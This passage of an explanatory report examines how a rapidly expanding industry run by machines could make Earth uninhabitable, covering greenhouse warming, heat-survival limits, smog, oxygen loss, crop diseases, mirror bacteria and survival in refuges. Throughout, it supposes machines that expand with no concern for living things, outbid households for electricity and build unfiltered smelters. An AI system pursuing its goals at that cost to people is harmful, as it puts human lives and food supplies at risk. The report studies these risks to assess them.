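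The formula gives figures that are too low for very high concentrations. Etminan, Myhre and colleagues (2016), in *Radiative forcing of carbon dioxide, methane, and nitrous oxide*, found forcings 9% higher than earlier formulas gave at high carbon dioxide levels, which would raise the figure of 7.4 W/m² to about 8.1. Byrne and Goldblatt (2014), in *Radiative forcing at high concentrations of well-mixed greenhouse gases*, calculated a forcing of 38.1 W/m² for air containing 5% carbon dioxide (50,000 parts per million). The simple formula gives only about 28 W/m² for that concentration, relative to the pre-industrial level of 280 parts per million.

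A fourfold rise from the pre-industrial level would bring carbon dioxide to 1,120 parts per million by volume. It is now about 430, and each additional part per million weighs 7.8 billion tonnes, so the air would have to gain about 5,400 billion tonnes. Trenberth and Smith note that oceans and plants take up roughly half of what people emit, so industry would have to release about 10,800 billion tonnes, or 280 years' worth of fossil fuel emissions at today's rate. If emissions doubled annually, industry would release that much in just over eight years.

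Forcing rises with the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, so each extra degree of warming takes more carbon dioxide than the last. Steady growth in emissions therefore has a diminishing effect, but exponential growth does not. Once emissions from the expansion dominated, the concentration would roughly double with every doubling of industry, adding another 3.7 W/m² each time. Waste heat from machines would also matter by then, adding about 10 W/m² at roughly 250 times today's energy use.

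Industry could cause the same warming with far less material. Tonne for tonne, some industrial gases trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide over a century, and a few last for thousands of years. They have a small effect today because factories make relatively little of them. According to NOAA's *Annual Greenhouse Gas Index (AGGI)*, the forcing from long-lived greenhouse gases rose by 56% between 1990 and 2025, and carbon dioxide caused 81% of the increase. RAND, an American research organisation, has examined whether the stronger gases could cause human extinction.

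Warming lags behind emissions because the oceans heat up slowly. In climate models where carbon dioxide quadruples instantly, roughly half of the eventual warming arrives in the first decade or so. After eight years of annual doubling, most of the carbon dioxide would have been emitted in the previous year or two, and most of its warming would still be to come.

### Testing how much heat people can survive

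The best-known estimate of how much warming would make places too hot for people comes from Sherwood and Huber (2010), *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*. They reasoned that skin has to stay at or below about 35°C to carry heat away from the body's core, which is near 37°C, and so set the limit at a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C. They calculated that some regions would begin to exceed this limit after about 7°C of global warming, and that places where most people now live would exceed it after 11 to 12°C.

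Later climate models lowered the first figure. In some of them, wet-bulb temperatures occasionally reach 35°C around the Persian Gulf and in South Asia after 3 to 4°C of warming, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*.

Researchers have also tested the 35°C limit on people. In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects* (2021), Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues asked volunteers to swallow a small thermometer and pedal very gently in a climate chamber. Every five minutes the researchers raised the heat or humidity slightly, until the volunteer's core temperature began to climb. On average this happened at 30 to 31°C wet-bulb in humid air, the range that Marino cites, and at 25 to 28°C in hot, dry air.

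When core temperature starts to climb, the body can no longer keep it stable, but death may still be many hours away. Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, measured how fast the danger grows. They first found the wet-bulb temperature at which core temperature began to climb in each of 12 volunteers, which averaged about 32.3°C. On other days, each volunteer spent up to nine hours in conditions slightly above or below that point.

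At about 33.7°C wet-bulb, core temperatures rose continuously, and the researchers projected that they would reach 40.2°C, a level associated with heat stroke, within ten hours. At about 30.9°C, core temperatures still rose slowly but would have taken more than 24 hours to reach that level, so a cool night could save someone.

Some evidence points to a limit above 35°C. *HomoTherm*, which presents a computer model of how the body gains and loses heat, compared four such models. With unlimited sweating, three of them put the limit above 37°C wet-bulb, partly because skin can get hotter than 35°C. But people cannot sweat without limit, and the volunteers in both chamber studies got into difficulty well below 35°C. Vecellio's volunteers were young, healthy people living in Pennsylvania. Older people would probably reach their limits sooner, and people from hotter climates might do better.

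If the wet-bulb limit is below 35°C, much less warming would expose most people to dangerous heat. The highest wet-bulb temperatures today are about 31°C. If 7°C of warming would raise them to 35°C, they rise by about 0.6°C per degree of warming. At that rate, most people would live in places that exceed a limit of 32.3°C after roughly 6 to 7°C of warming, instead of the 11 to 12°C needed for a limit of 35°C. This rough estimate is within the range of warming expected from a fourfold rise in carbon dioxide. *Greatly enhanced risk to humans* (2023), which used the lower experimental limits with climate models, found that exposure rises sharply at 3°C of warming.

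Exposure to dangerous heat does not always kill. ANU's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) describes a study of six recent heatwaves, all of which passed the calculated survival limit for older people in direct sun. Five were associated with at least 1,000 deaths each, but most people in those places survived because they could find shade, water or cooling. Households could lose fans and air conditioning during power cuts, or if machines outbid them for electricity. Harvests might fail first, since crops in open fields cannot be sheltered from the heat.

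### Smog kills people and crops regionally

Ozone near the ground is a pollutant that irritates the lungs and damages leaves. It forms when sunlight acts on exhaust gases and other fumes. Sulfur dioxide comes mainly from burning coal and oil and from smelting metals, and it helps form acid rain. Fine particles are the most harmful part of smog, and they are small enough to travel deep into the lungs.

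In *State of Global Air 2024*, the Health Effects Institute estimated that air pollution contributed to 8.1 million deaths in 2021. Outdoor fine particles accounted for 4.7 million of them, smoke from household stoves for 3.1 million, and ground-level ozone for about 490,000. Air pollution is one of the largest causes of death, but the total is only about 0.1% of the world's population.

The risk of death rises more slowly as air gets dirtier, so multiplying those deaths by the growth of industry would exaggerate the danger. In December 1952, coal smoke covered London for five days, at concentrations dozens of times higher than most people breathe today. It killed up to 12,000 of the city's eight million people, or 0.15%. A smog like that lasting all year would kill many more, but nobody knows whether it would kill most of a city's people.

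Ground-level ozone also reduces harvests. Mills and colleagues (2018) estimated that farmers lost 12% of their soya beans, 7% of their wheat, 6% of their maize and 4% of their rice to it in 2010–2012. The lost crops totalled 227 million tonnes a year, enough to keep more than a billion people alive on the survival ration. Even if these losses quadrupled, farmers would lose less than 30% of their wheat, which the world could make up by feeding less grain to animals. The losses may also grow more slowly than emissions, since extra exhaust can reduce ozone in air that is already very polluted.

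These pollutants do most of their harm within a region because rain soon washes out most fine particles and ground-level ozone lasts only a few weeks. Industry now releases 70 to 80 million tonnes of sulfur dioxide a year, over half as much as the Laki eruption released in eight months. Because these emissions are spread across many countries and throughout the year, they don't affect any one country nearly as severely as Laki affected Iceland. But if machines built smelters and coal plants without filters across a farming region, people there could face toxic air and ruined pasture while people on another continent breathed normally.

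### How long the oxygen would last

Industry could in principle use up the oxygen that people breathe. Burning carbon combines 12 tonnes of carbon with 32 tonnes of oxygen, as Trenberth and Smith's figures reflect. A common round number for all the fossil fuel that people could extract is 5,000 billion tonnes of carbon. Burning that much would use

5,000 × 32/12 ≈ 13,300 billion tonnes of oxygen

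The atmosphere contains about 1.19 million billion tonnes of oxygen, so the loss would be about 1.1%. Oxygen would fall from 20.9% of the air to 20.7%. Breathing that air would be like moving to a place about 100 metres higher. Oil and gas also contain hydrogen, which uses extra oxygen when it burns, but including it would not raise the loss much above 1.5%.

Reducing oxygen to 10% of the air, near the level at which people lose consciousness, would require burning about 230,000 billion tonnes of carbon, or 46 times as much. If the resulting carbon dioxide stayed in the air, its concentration would reach about 11%, enough to kill people even with plenty of oxygen.

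The death of all plants wouldn't suffocate people either, because they would starve long before oxygen ran short. The atmosphere holds a vast reserve of oxygen, and dead plants use it up only as they rot or burn. Living plants and soils hold roughly 2,000 to 3,000 billion tonnes of carbon. If all of that carbon combined with oxygen, the air would lose well under 1% of its oxygen.

### Which changes need the least industry

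Tonnage alone can be misleading, because releasing a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide by burning coal is easier than manufacturing a billion tonnes of a complex chemical. The table therefore also compares each amount with a familiar industry. It lists the changes that need the smallest amounts first.

| Change | Material needed | Compared with industry today |
|---|---|---|
| Deadly regional smog | Amounts already in the air | Kills about 0.1% of humanity a year |
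| Loss of two-thirds of the ozone layer | About 0.4 billion tonnes of CFCs | Less than one year's plastic production |
| Several degrees of warming from the strongest greenhouse gases | Thousands of times less than with carbon dioxide | Far more of these gases than factories make now |
| Fourfold rise in carbon dioxide | About 10,800 billion tonnes released | 280 years of fossil fuel emissions |
| Poison at 100 parts per million everywhere | At least 515 billion tonnes | Over 1,000 years of plastic production |
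| Oxygen down to 10% | About 230,000 billion tonnes of carbon burned | More than 20,000 years of fossil fuel emissions |

How likely each change is depends on more than how much industry it needs. Machines would release large amounts of CFCs or strong greenhouse gases only if they had a use for them, and substitutes already exist for many purposes. Any industry that burns coal, oil or gas emits carbon dioxide, so an expansion could quadruple it even if the machines had no use for the gas. An economy run on solar or nuclear power might not release large amounts of any of these gases.

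Industry could destroy most of the ozone layer at about its current size. If emissions doubled every year, then by the time carbon dioxide had quadrupled, industry would be using about 250 times as much energy as it does today, or about 4% of the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. It would take between four and five more doublings for industry's energy use to equal all of that sunlight. At one doubling a year, many people would probably still be alive at that point, because much of the warming would not have arrived yet. At one doubling every ten years, people would first have to live through more than forty years of rising heat.

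## Evidence on organisms that could damage whole ecosystems

Destroying most of the ozone layer would take hundreds of millions of tonnes of CFCs, but a disease can start from a few infected plants or animals because the organism that causes it multiplies. An organism that never infected people could still starve them by destroying crops, livestock or the wild species that farms depend on. A careless industry could carry an existing organism to a new continent or let an engineered one escape.

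### Four outbreaks and their limits

Trade and travel have already brought several diseases to plants and animals with little resistance to them.

| Outbreak | Damage | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Potato blight, Europe, from 1845 | Ireland lost about 30% of its potatoes in 1845 and nearly 90% in 1846 | Spares grain, and spreads poorly in dry weather |
| Rinderpest, Africa, from the late 1880s | Killed 80–90% of cattle in many regions | Infects only cattle and other cloven-hoofed animals, and survivors became immune |
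| Chestnut blight, North America, from 1904 | Killed about 4 billion trees in 50 years | Does little harm to most other trees, and Asian chestnuts resist it |
| Amphibian chytrid fungus, worldwide, identified in the 1990s | Over 500 species declined, including about 90 that died out | Infects amphibians, dies at about 30°C, and some species tolerate it |

About a million people died in the Irish famine, an eighth of the population. Belgium lost nearly 90% of its potatoes in 1845, but only about 1% of Belgians died, according to estimates by Vanhaute, Paping and Ó Gráda (2006). Many poor Irish families ate almost nothing but potatoes, while Belgians ate more grain. Potato blight was mild in Ireland in 1847, but farmers had few seed potatoes left and planted only a fraction of the usual area. Government soup kitchens fed about three million people a day there that summer, but closed in the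 autumn while the famine was still under way.

Rinderpest, a viral disease of cattle, caused famine partly because farmers who lost their oxen could not plough. Ethiopia may have lost a third of its people between 1888 and 1892, though drought and locusts contributed and nobody counted the dead. The virus also killed buffalo and wildebeest. After vets vaccinated cattle around the Serengeti, wildebeest numbers there rose from about 250,000 in the early 1960s to more than a million by the late 1970s. Vaccination eradicated the disease worldwide by 2011. A new cattle plague would be especially dangerous after a worldwide loss of infrastructure, when farmers would need cattle to replace their tractors.

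American chestnuts had made up as much as a quarter of the hardwoods in parts of the Appalachian Mountains. Oaks, maples and hickories replaced them, so the forest survived. The chestnut roots also survived, because soil microbes suppress the fungus that killed the trunks, but the new shoots usually die before they can produce seed.

The chytrid fungus has come closest to damaging a whole class of animals. *Amphibian fauna of Pakistan with notes on future prospects of research* gives the losses in the table and counts 8,378 known amphibian species, so the fungus has reduced the populations of about 6% of species, including the 1% it wiped out. These figures are uncertain because amphibians also face pollution and habitat loss. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* reports that extinctions caused by infection are hard to distinguish from those with other causes. *Silent Springs*,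 a 2009 review, attributes amphibian losses mainly to habitat loss and other human changes.

The chytrid fungus can devastate frogs even in places people have left alone. In *Witnessing extinction in real time*, a biologist describes returning to a protected site in Central America in December 1996 and finding dozens of dead or dying animals, although the habitat was intact and the weather ideal for frogs. A disease with a single host usually fades as the host becomes rare, but chytrid can keep killing a rare frog because hardier species nearby carry it. In one Panamanian forest, the number of snake species also fell after the frogs died, but the forest remained.

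None of the four outbreaks caused a general collapse of plant or animal life. To infect a host, a pathogen usually has to attach to the host's cells, get past its defences and feed on it, and the molecules the pathogen uses for these steps work only in certain species.

Host range also limits how much food a crop disease could destroy. Wheat makes up a little over a quarter of the world's grain and maize about two-fifths. With strict rationing, the world could lose 44% of its grain harvest and still feed everyone, so it could barely survive losing all of either crop. If it lost both, the remaining grain would support only about half of humanity. Some fungi infect both wheat and maize, but none has destroyed most of either crop worldwide.

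### The bacterium that was supposed to kill all plants

In the 1980s, researchers engineered a soil bacterium, *Klebsiella planticola*, to turn crop waste into alcohol. For *Effects of Klebsiella planticola SDF20 on soil biota and wheat growth* (1999), Holmes, Ingham and colleagues added the engineered strain to containers of sandy soil where wheat was growing. The wheat died, while wheat in soil with the parent strain, which lacked the added alcohol gene, survived. The researchers called the work a first step and wanted further study of what might happen outdoors.

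Elaine Ingham, a soil scientist and one of the researchers, went much further in evidence to New Zealand's Royal Commission on Genetic Modification. In *Dr. Elaine Ingham's Testimony (Executive Summary)*, Ingham (2001) argued that the bacterium would probably spread around the world, enter the roots of all land plants and kill them with alcohol. She listed wheat, maize, barley, vegetables, trees and "conceivably all terrestrial plants" as likely losses. She also said that the US Environmental Protection Agency had approved the bacterium for field trials.

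Later that month, the scientists Walter, Berridge and Tribe challenged Ingham's evidence in *Evidence in Rebuttal*. They pointed out that the experiment had used one variety of wheat in one sandy soil. The bacteria fell from about 100 million per gram of soil to about 100 per gram in eight weeks. The soil contained 20 micrograms of alcohol per millilitre, while harming plants takes about 10 milligrams per millilitre, or 500 times as much. Ingham had told the commission that the wheat "turned into slime" within seven days, but the paper on the experiment reported wilted, yellowing plants at eight weeks.

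The three also found no record of approval for a field trial, and the paper Ingham had cited in her testimony did not exist. She replaced the citation with the 1999 paper. In a later correction, quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *Did you hear the story about the GMO that nearly destroyed the world?* (2025), she withdrew the statement about field trials and called the death of land plants "an extrapolation from the laboratory evidence". The Green Party, which had called her as a witness, asked the commission to disregard the claim.

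Ingham's critics had their own interests. They submitted their evidence through the Life Sciences Network, which *GE parties fight to finish* (Beston, 2001) described as a group of industry bodies and scientists who supported genetic engineering. But the figures for bacteria and alcohol came from the paper Ingham had co-written.

Walter and colleagues suggested that the large number of bacteria might have harmed the wheat, but that is hard to reconcile with the fact that plants given the parent strain survived. The experiment is therefore reasonable evidence that the engineered strain harmed wheat under those conditions, though alcohol is an unlikely cause. It is very weak evidence that the strain could survive in ordinary soil, let alone spread around the world. *Bioengineered microbes for soil health restoration* reports that engineered microbes generally struggle to establish themselves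 in soil because they must compete with native ones.

Companies now develop related bacteria for use on farms. *Regulatory review and governance gaps for genetically engineered microbes* examines a safety paper by staff of Pivot Bio, which uses *Klebsiella variicola* as a fertilizer. They cited a set of tests showing no toxicity or disease, but the review found only one such test in public information. Such limited testing could allow the release of a harmful microbe, though the damage would most likely be local.

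### Why mirror bacteria might escape natural controls

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. Mirror bacteria would have the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made mirror bacteria, and they could not evolve from existing life.

Biologists were once enthusiastic about mirror life. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, early supporters imagined an industrial biology that would not interact with other life and would be safe from infection and decay. A manufacturer with no concern for living things might still want those advantages.

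In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* about mirror bacteria, which several of them had hoped to see created. Their fields included immunology, ecology and synthetic biology (Stanford University, 2024). In a technical report of almost 300 pages, they warned that mirror bacteria could drive vulnerable plants and animals to extinction, and that losing important species could then disrupt whole ecosystems, according to excerpts published by Hanks.

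Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, explain why the usual controls on bacteria might fail against mirror bacteria. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit particular molecules, and mirror molecules would mostly not fit. Even if immune cells swallowed mirror bacteria, the immune cells' enzymes would have trouble breaking them down. Plants also rely on such receptors, so crops might be vulnerable too. In soil and water, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not reproduce inside mirror cells, and microscopic predators could not digest those cells properly.

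Mirror bacteria would also have trouble feeding, because much of their natural food would have the wrong handedness. Some nutrients have no handedness, however, and Cooper and Sweere expect these to slow growth without starving the bacteria. Whether a population of *N* bacteria grows depends on

dN/dt = (b − d)N

where *b* is the rate at which they divide and *d* the rate at which they die. Suppose an ordinary population is stable, with both rates at 1.0 per day. If poor nutrition cut a mirror population's *b* to 0.5 and the lack of predators cut *d* to 0.3, it would double about every three and a half days. But if drying, cold and other causes kept *d* at 0.6, the population would halve every week. Nobody has measured these rates for mirror bacteria, so the outcome in real soil is unknown.

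In one test that Cooper and Sweere cite, researchers could still detect a piece of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, while ordinary DNA lasted only a day. This confirms that natural enzymes have difficulty destroying mirror molecules. But to survive, a living mirror cell would also have to find food and withstand drying and changes in temperature.

Cooper and Sweere use inherited immune disorders as an analogy for the danger mirror bacteria pose to people. Two disorders that each disable part of the immune response kill at least 40% of patients despite aggressive treatment. But those patients face ordinary germs, which have mechanisms for invading human tissue. These mechanisms would probably fail in mirror bacteria, which would have to enter through wounds or other breaches and do harm by multiplying. The analogy therefore supports concern about infection but can't provide a death rate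 for mirror bacteria.

### Objections to the warning

The immune system would have some defence against mirror microbes. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* notes that some natural bacteria have mirror-form amino acids in their outer layers, and that these can provoke antibodies. A vaccine made with such amino acids helped immune cells attack anthrax bacteria. The paper expresses doubt that these responses would be enough for survival, because the body probably could not process mirror proteins for the immune cells that coordinate much of its defence.

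How much a partial defence would help depends on how the immune system's parts work together. Parts that work in parallel could compensate for those that fail, but if each part depends on the one before, a single failure could disable the whole response. Cooper and Sweere acknowledge that the interactions are too complex to model with confidence. Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which promotes discussion of these risks, so their paper is not a neutral review.

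Michael Kay, a biochemist and one of the 38 researchers, also said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was too little information to estimate the risk definitively. The group nevertheless recommended prohibiting research that aims to create mirror bacteria, because removing them from the environment might be impossible. Some existing antibiotics should work against them, but doctors normally rely on a patient's immune system to kill the remaining bacteria, and nobody could treat whole forests or oceans.

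Other researchers want the benefits to get more attention. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* says that most discussion has focused on the dangers. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes one speaker's account of possible uses in new drugs and in antibodies that the body's enzymes could not break down. But chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a living mirror cell, so not all of these benefits depend on creating one.

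Past epidemics can neither confirm nor refute the warning, because potato blight and rinderpest could infect only particular hosts, while the concern about mirror bacteria is that almost no host could recognise them. If that concern is right, the same bacterium might infect wheat, maize and cattle. The *Klebsiella* claim is a reason for caution, since Ingham also reasoned from a laboratory effect to a worldwide disaster without showing that the organism could persist. The mirror researchers have examined persistence in much more detail, but they still have to infer it from molecules and ordinary bacteria.

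### Policy and research in 2026

RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to create mirror life in 10 to 30 years, and describes policy discussions as still emerging. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) reports that some scientists want a ban or heavy restrictions.

There is wide agreement that nobody should create a mirror organism, but much less about which earlier research to stop. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) finds that preventing its creation is proving difficult, partly because research on mirror molecules could also lead to better medicines. Banning only the final step might come too late, but a much broader ban would block useful chemistry.

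Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty without making a mirror organism. Cooper and Sweere suggest studying how ordinary bacteria grow on mirror nutrients, the reverse of mirror bacteria living on ordinary nutrients in nature. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a way to detect mirror life from the light its molecules give off. Early detection might help protect a hospital or a greenhouse, but Cooper and Sweere think it would be essentially impossible to remove mirror bacteria from an open environment.

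## Evidence on survival in bunkers, islands and other refuges

A refuge is a place where a group could outlive a global catastrophe. If a plant disease or a mirror bacterium spread through the world's soil and water, for example, people might still grow food in a sealed greenhouse or on an island it had not reached. Nearly all the research is about outlasting a temporary shock, such as a volcanic eruption, a pandemic or a nuclear war. The people inside then have to last until conditions improve, which might take months or about ten years. If the cause continues, as an industrial expansion might, they have to raise children there and replace everything that wears out, while the world outside stays hostile or gets worse.

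Refuges could prevent extinction but could hardly prevent most people from dying. Ten years of grain for everyone alive would weigh about 17 billion tonnes, nearly six annual world harvests. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, accepts that stocked and staffed shelters would be an unimpressive way to save lives for the money. Their value might lie in allowing future generations to exist.

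### Which islands rank highest

*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* found that strict quarantine at ports delayed the arrival of influenza or prevented it in at least four places. The islands of American Samoa had no deaths from the disease, while nearby Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its people.

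Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics*, compared 20 island states in nine areas that affect resilience. A later analysis, *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored highest (0.71), followed by New Zealand (0.64) and Iceland (0.58).

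For nuclear winter, Boyd and Wilson reduced each country's food production per person by the losses in Xia's simulations. With 150 Tg of soot, only five of 38 island nations would still produce 2,200 kcal per person a day.

| Island nation | Food produced at 150 Tg, kcal per person a day | Extra people it could feed |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | 9,483 | 85 million |
| New Zealand | 4,000 | 4.2 million |
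| Iceland | 3,486 | 214,000 |
| Vanuatu | 3,146 | 132,000 |
| Solomon Islands | 2,939 | 231,000 |

These figures come from a preprint, and peer review changed some of them but not the main conclusions. Together the five countries could feed about 120 million people, or 1.5% of humanity, if they kept their farms working and shared the food.

Boyd and Wilson also ranked eight island nations on factors such as energy, manufacturing, education and political stability. Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. But an average can hide a fatal weakness, because a country with good schools and a stable government can still starve if it runs out of diesel.

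Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026), in *No Place to Hide?*, reviewed 152 documents on resilience to sunlight loss, infrastructure loss and pandemics. They found no place that could withstand every type of catastrophe. Australia did best, though even it would need trade. They counted how often each country was named, or its strengths described, in the literature, and they warn against treating the result as a definitive ranking. Boyd co-wrote the review, so its agreement with his rankings does not independently confirm them.

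Turchin and Green, in *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, looked for much smaller and more remote places. They wanted an island thousands of kilometres from large settlements, with fertile land, energy, a harbour, high ground against tsunamis and preferably no airport. They described 15 candidates but did not score them numerically.

Kerguelen, a French archipelago in the southern Indian Ocean, is one of the refuges Turchin and Green favour most. It is about 3,000 km from Réunion, and the return voyage takes 28 days. They class it as able to sustain itself, but its research station, where about 45 people live, gets its supplies by ship. Summers average only about 8°C, too cold to ripen most grain, so survivors would depend heavily on fish, seabirds and other animals. They might also be unable to leave, because the islands have no large trees for building ships.

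### New Zealand's milk, diesel and machine parts

New Zealand normally exports 3.9 times as much food energy as its people eat. In Xia's simulation, 150 Tg of soot reduces its yields by 61%, but Boyd and Wilson calculated that the dairy products it now exports could still provide 142% of the population's food energy. Producing them requires daily milk collection, large factories, and imported fuel and fertilizer.

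In *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, Wilson, Payne and Boyd (2023) examined whether hardy crops could feed New Zealand. They used linear programming, which finds the best solution within fixed limits, to calculate the smallest area that could give everyone about 2,080 kcal and 81 grams of protein a day. Wheat and carrots were the most efficient combination. At current production, however, the country's frost-resistant crops would fall 26% short of the population's needs even in normal weather, and 71% short in a nuclear winter with 150 Tg of soot. Farmers would have to plant far more of these crops to meet those needs.

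New Zealand also imports all its refined fuel. In *Mitigating imported fuel dependency in agricultural production*, Boyd, Ragnarsson and colleagues calculated how much diesel the country would need to feed its whole population on a single product, including transport from the farm to a processing plant. The table shows their easiest case, with 20-kilometre round trips, and their hardest, with 100-kilometre trips and a severe nuclear winter.

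| Food | Diesel a year in the normal climate, 20 km trips | Diesel a year at 150 Tg, 100 km trips |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 5.4 million litres | 14.7 million litres |
| Potatoes | 12.3 million litres | 37.5 million litres |
| Dairy | 38.7 million litres | 107.6 million litres |

The study assumed a reserve of 213 million litres of diesel, which the country normally uses in 21 days. In theory, that could support wheat farming for 14 years in the hardest case, or dairy farming for two. But diesel usually keeps for only 6 to 24 months, and hospitals, waterworks and food shops would need some of it too. Even if the country cut its total use by 90%, the reserve would last only about seven months.

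Farmers could make their own fuel from canola, an oilseed crop. Boyd and colleagues estimated that fuelling wheat farms would take about 4,600 hectares of canola in the normal climate and 35,000 in the worst case. An existing food-oil plant has roughly enough capacity for this, about 14 million litres a year, but someone would still have to build the equipment to turn the oil into diesel.

New Zealand's government enlarged its diesel reserve in 2026, while war was disrupting fuel supplies from the Middle East. It bought about nine days' worth of extra diesel in April (1News, *'Backup buffer'*, 2026) and in October extended the storage agreement to August 2027 (Xinhua, *New Zealand extends strategic diesel reserve to August 2027*, 2026). The purchase gives the country more time to introduce rationing but is far too small to replace imports for several years.

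Machine parts may be harder to replace than fuel. New Zealand cannot make many of the spare parts that its farm and food-processing machines need, according to the University of Otago (2023). Boyd and Wilson warn that loss of trade could eventually reduce the country to 18th-century farming. That would be disastrous for an industrial society, but it would not in itself mean extinction, since people have survived on such farming before.

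### Stocking a bunker for ten years

In *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) argue that well-designed refuges could keep a small population alive until it could rebuild. They recommend isolation, among other qualities, but the more completely a bunker cuts people off from the surface, the more they have to store or produce for themselves.

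Suppose 1,000 people each eat 0.56 kg of grain a day, slightly more than the survival ration. In ten years they need

1,000 × 0.56 kg × 3,652 days ≈ 2,050 tonnes

This much wheat would fill slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool and, at $250 a tonne, cost about half a million dollars. Dry wheat can stay edible for decades if sealed from oxygen. People would also need fat, vitamins and minerals, but these would weigh much less than the grain.

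Other supplies are heavier. The table is for a sealed bunker that recycles nothing and uses an average of half a kilowatt per person for fans, pumps, lights and cooking.

| Supply | Per person a day | 1,000 people for ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Grain | 0.56 kg | 2,050 tonnes |
| Oxygen | 0.84 kg | 3,100 tonnes |
| Drinking water | 2 litres | 7,300 tonnes |
| Diesel for electricity | 2.9 kg | 10,500 tonnes |

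A bunker needs no stored oxygen if the outside air is breathable after filtering. Otherwise it must be sealed, and the carbon dioxide people exhale soon becomes dangerous. With 50 cubic metres of air per person, its concentration would rise by about one percentage point a day, and people would lose consciousness after about a week. Equipment can remove the gas, but it needs power or a steady supply of chemicals.

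Diesel is a poor source of power for a sealed bunker because it deteriorates in storage and consumes more than three times its weight in oxygen when burned. A nuclear reactor or geothermal plant would avoid both problems but would need skilled operators and spare parts.

Growing food underground takes far more electricity than keeping people alive on stored food. The survival ration supplies energy at an average rate of 93 watts. If lamps and crops turn 2% of the electricity they use into edible energy, growing one person's food takes about 4.6 kilowatts continuously. The diesel needed to generate that electricity for ten years would weigh almost 50 times as much as the grain it replaced. Storing grain is therefore much easier for a ten-year stay, but people staying a hundred years would have to grow food because few stored foods would last that long.

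A bunker with surplus wheat could still fail for lack of one part, such as a pump seal. Choosing which spares to store is difficult because nobody knows which parts will fail. If a bunker has 500 essential parts that each last 20 years on average, about 25 will fail every year and 250 in ten years.

Many existing shelters would not support people for nearly as long. Switzerland has enough shelter places for its whole population, but they are meant for stays of days or weeks.

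### Experiments in sealed habitats

Space researchers have tested how well people can live on recycled air and water and on food they grow themselves.

| Experiment | Crew | Duration | Share of food grown inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOS-3, Soviet Union, 1972–73 | 3 | 180 days | Roughly half at best, though published figures vary |
| Biosphere 2, United States, 1991–93 | 8 | 2 years | About 80% |
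| Biosphere 2, second crew, 1994 | 7 | 6½ months | Nearly all |
| Lunar Palace 1, China, 2014 | 3 | 105 days | About 55% |
| Lunar Palace 1, 2017–18 | 8, in alternating teams of 4 | 370 days | Roughly 75–80% |

Biosphere 2, in Arizona, was by far the largest sealed habitat. Its glass buildings covered 1.27 hectares and contained a farm, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. During the crew's first 16 months inside, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%. The crew became tired and short of breath, and the managers eventually pumped in oxygen from outside.

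Severinghaus and colleagues (1994) found that Biosphere 2 lost oxygen because microbes in its rich farm soil used it faster than the plants could replace it. The microbes also gave off carbon dioxide, which should have built up and revealed the cause. But the bare concrete inside the building absorbed much of it, which nobody had planned for, and this locked away oxygen that plants could otherwise have released.

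The first crew also went hungry. Cloudy winters and pests reduced the harvests, and crew members lost about 16% of their body weight on average. They ate some food from before the doors closed as well. The second crew did better with improved crops and methods, but stayed for a much shorter time.

In BIOS-3, in Siberia, algae and crops grown under powerful lamps supplied nearly all the crew's oxygen, while the crew brought in dried meat and other food. In Lunar Palace 1, in Beijing, crews grew grain and vegetables and raised mealworms for protein. Its 370-day run is good evidence that a small, carefully managed system can recycle air and water for a year.

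All these habitats used electricity, equipment and spare parts from outside, and staff could open the door in an emergency. The crews were small and healthy, and nobody had children inside. The experiments support the idea that people could survive a shock of a year or two in a refuge, but they are much weaker evidence that people could live in one for generations, since the longest experiment lasted two years and needed extra oxygen.

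### How many people a refuge needs

In a small population, people's children increasingly have to marry relatives. Harmful gene variants that do little damage when inherited from one parent then more often come from both. Geneticists estimate the remaining genetic variation after *t* generations as

Hₜ = H₀ × (1 − 1/(2N))ᵗ

where H₀ is the variation at the start and N is the effective breeding number, the size of an ideal population that would lose variation at the same rate.

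| Effective breeding number | Lost in one generation | Lost in 10 generations | Lost in 40 generations, about 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 40% | 87% |
| 50 | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |

The effective number is usually well below the number of residents, because some are too old or too young to have children and some families are larger than others. An uneven balance of the sexes lowers it too. With M men and F women having children,

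N = 4MF/(M + F)

so 10 men and 90 women count as only 36 breeders, while 50 of each count as 100.

Turchin and Green suggest a refuge population of 100 to 1,000, citing minimums of 50 for the short term and 500 for the long term. But the study they cite, by Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), recommended doubling those traditional figures to 100 and 1,000. Both are effective population sizes, so a refuge would need more residents than that.

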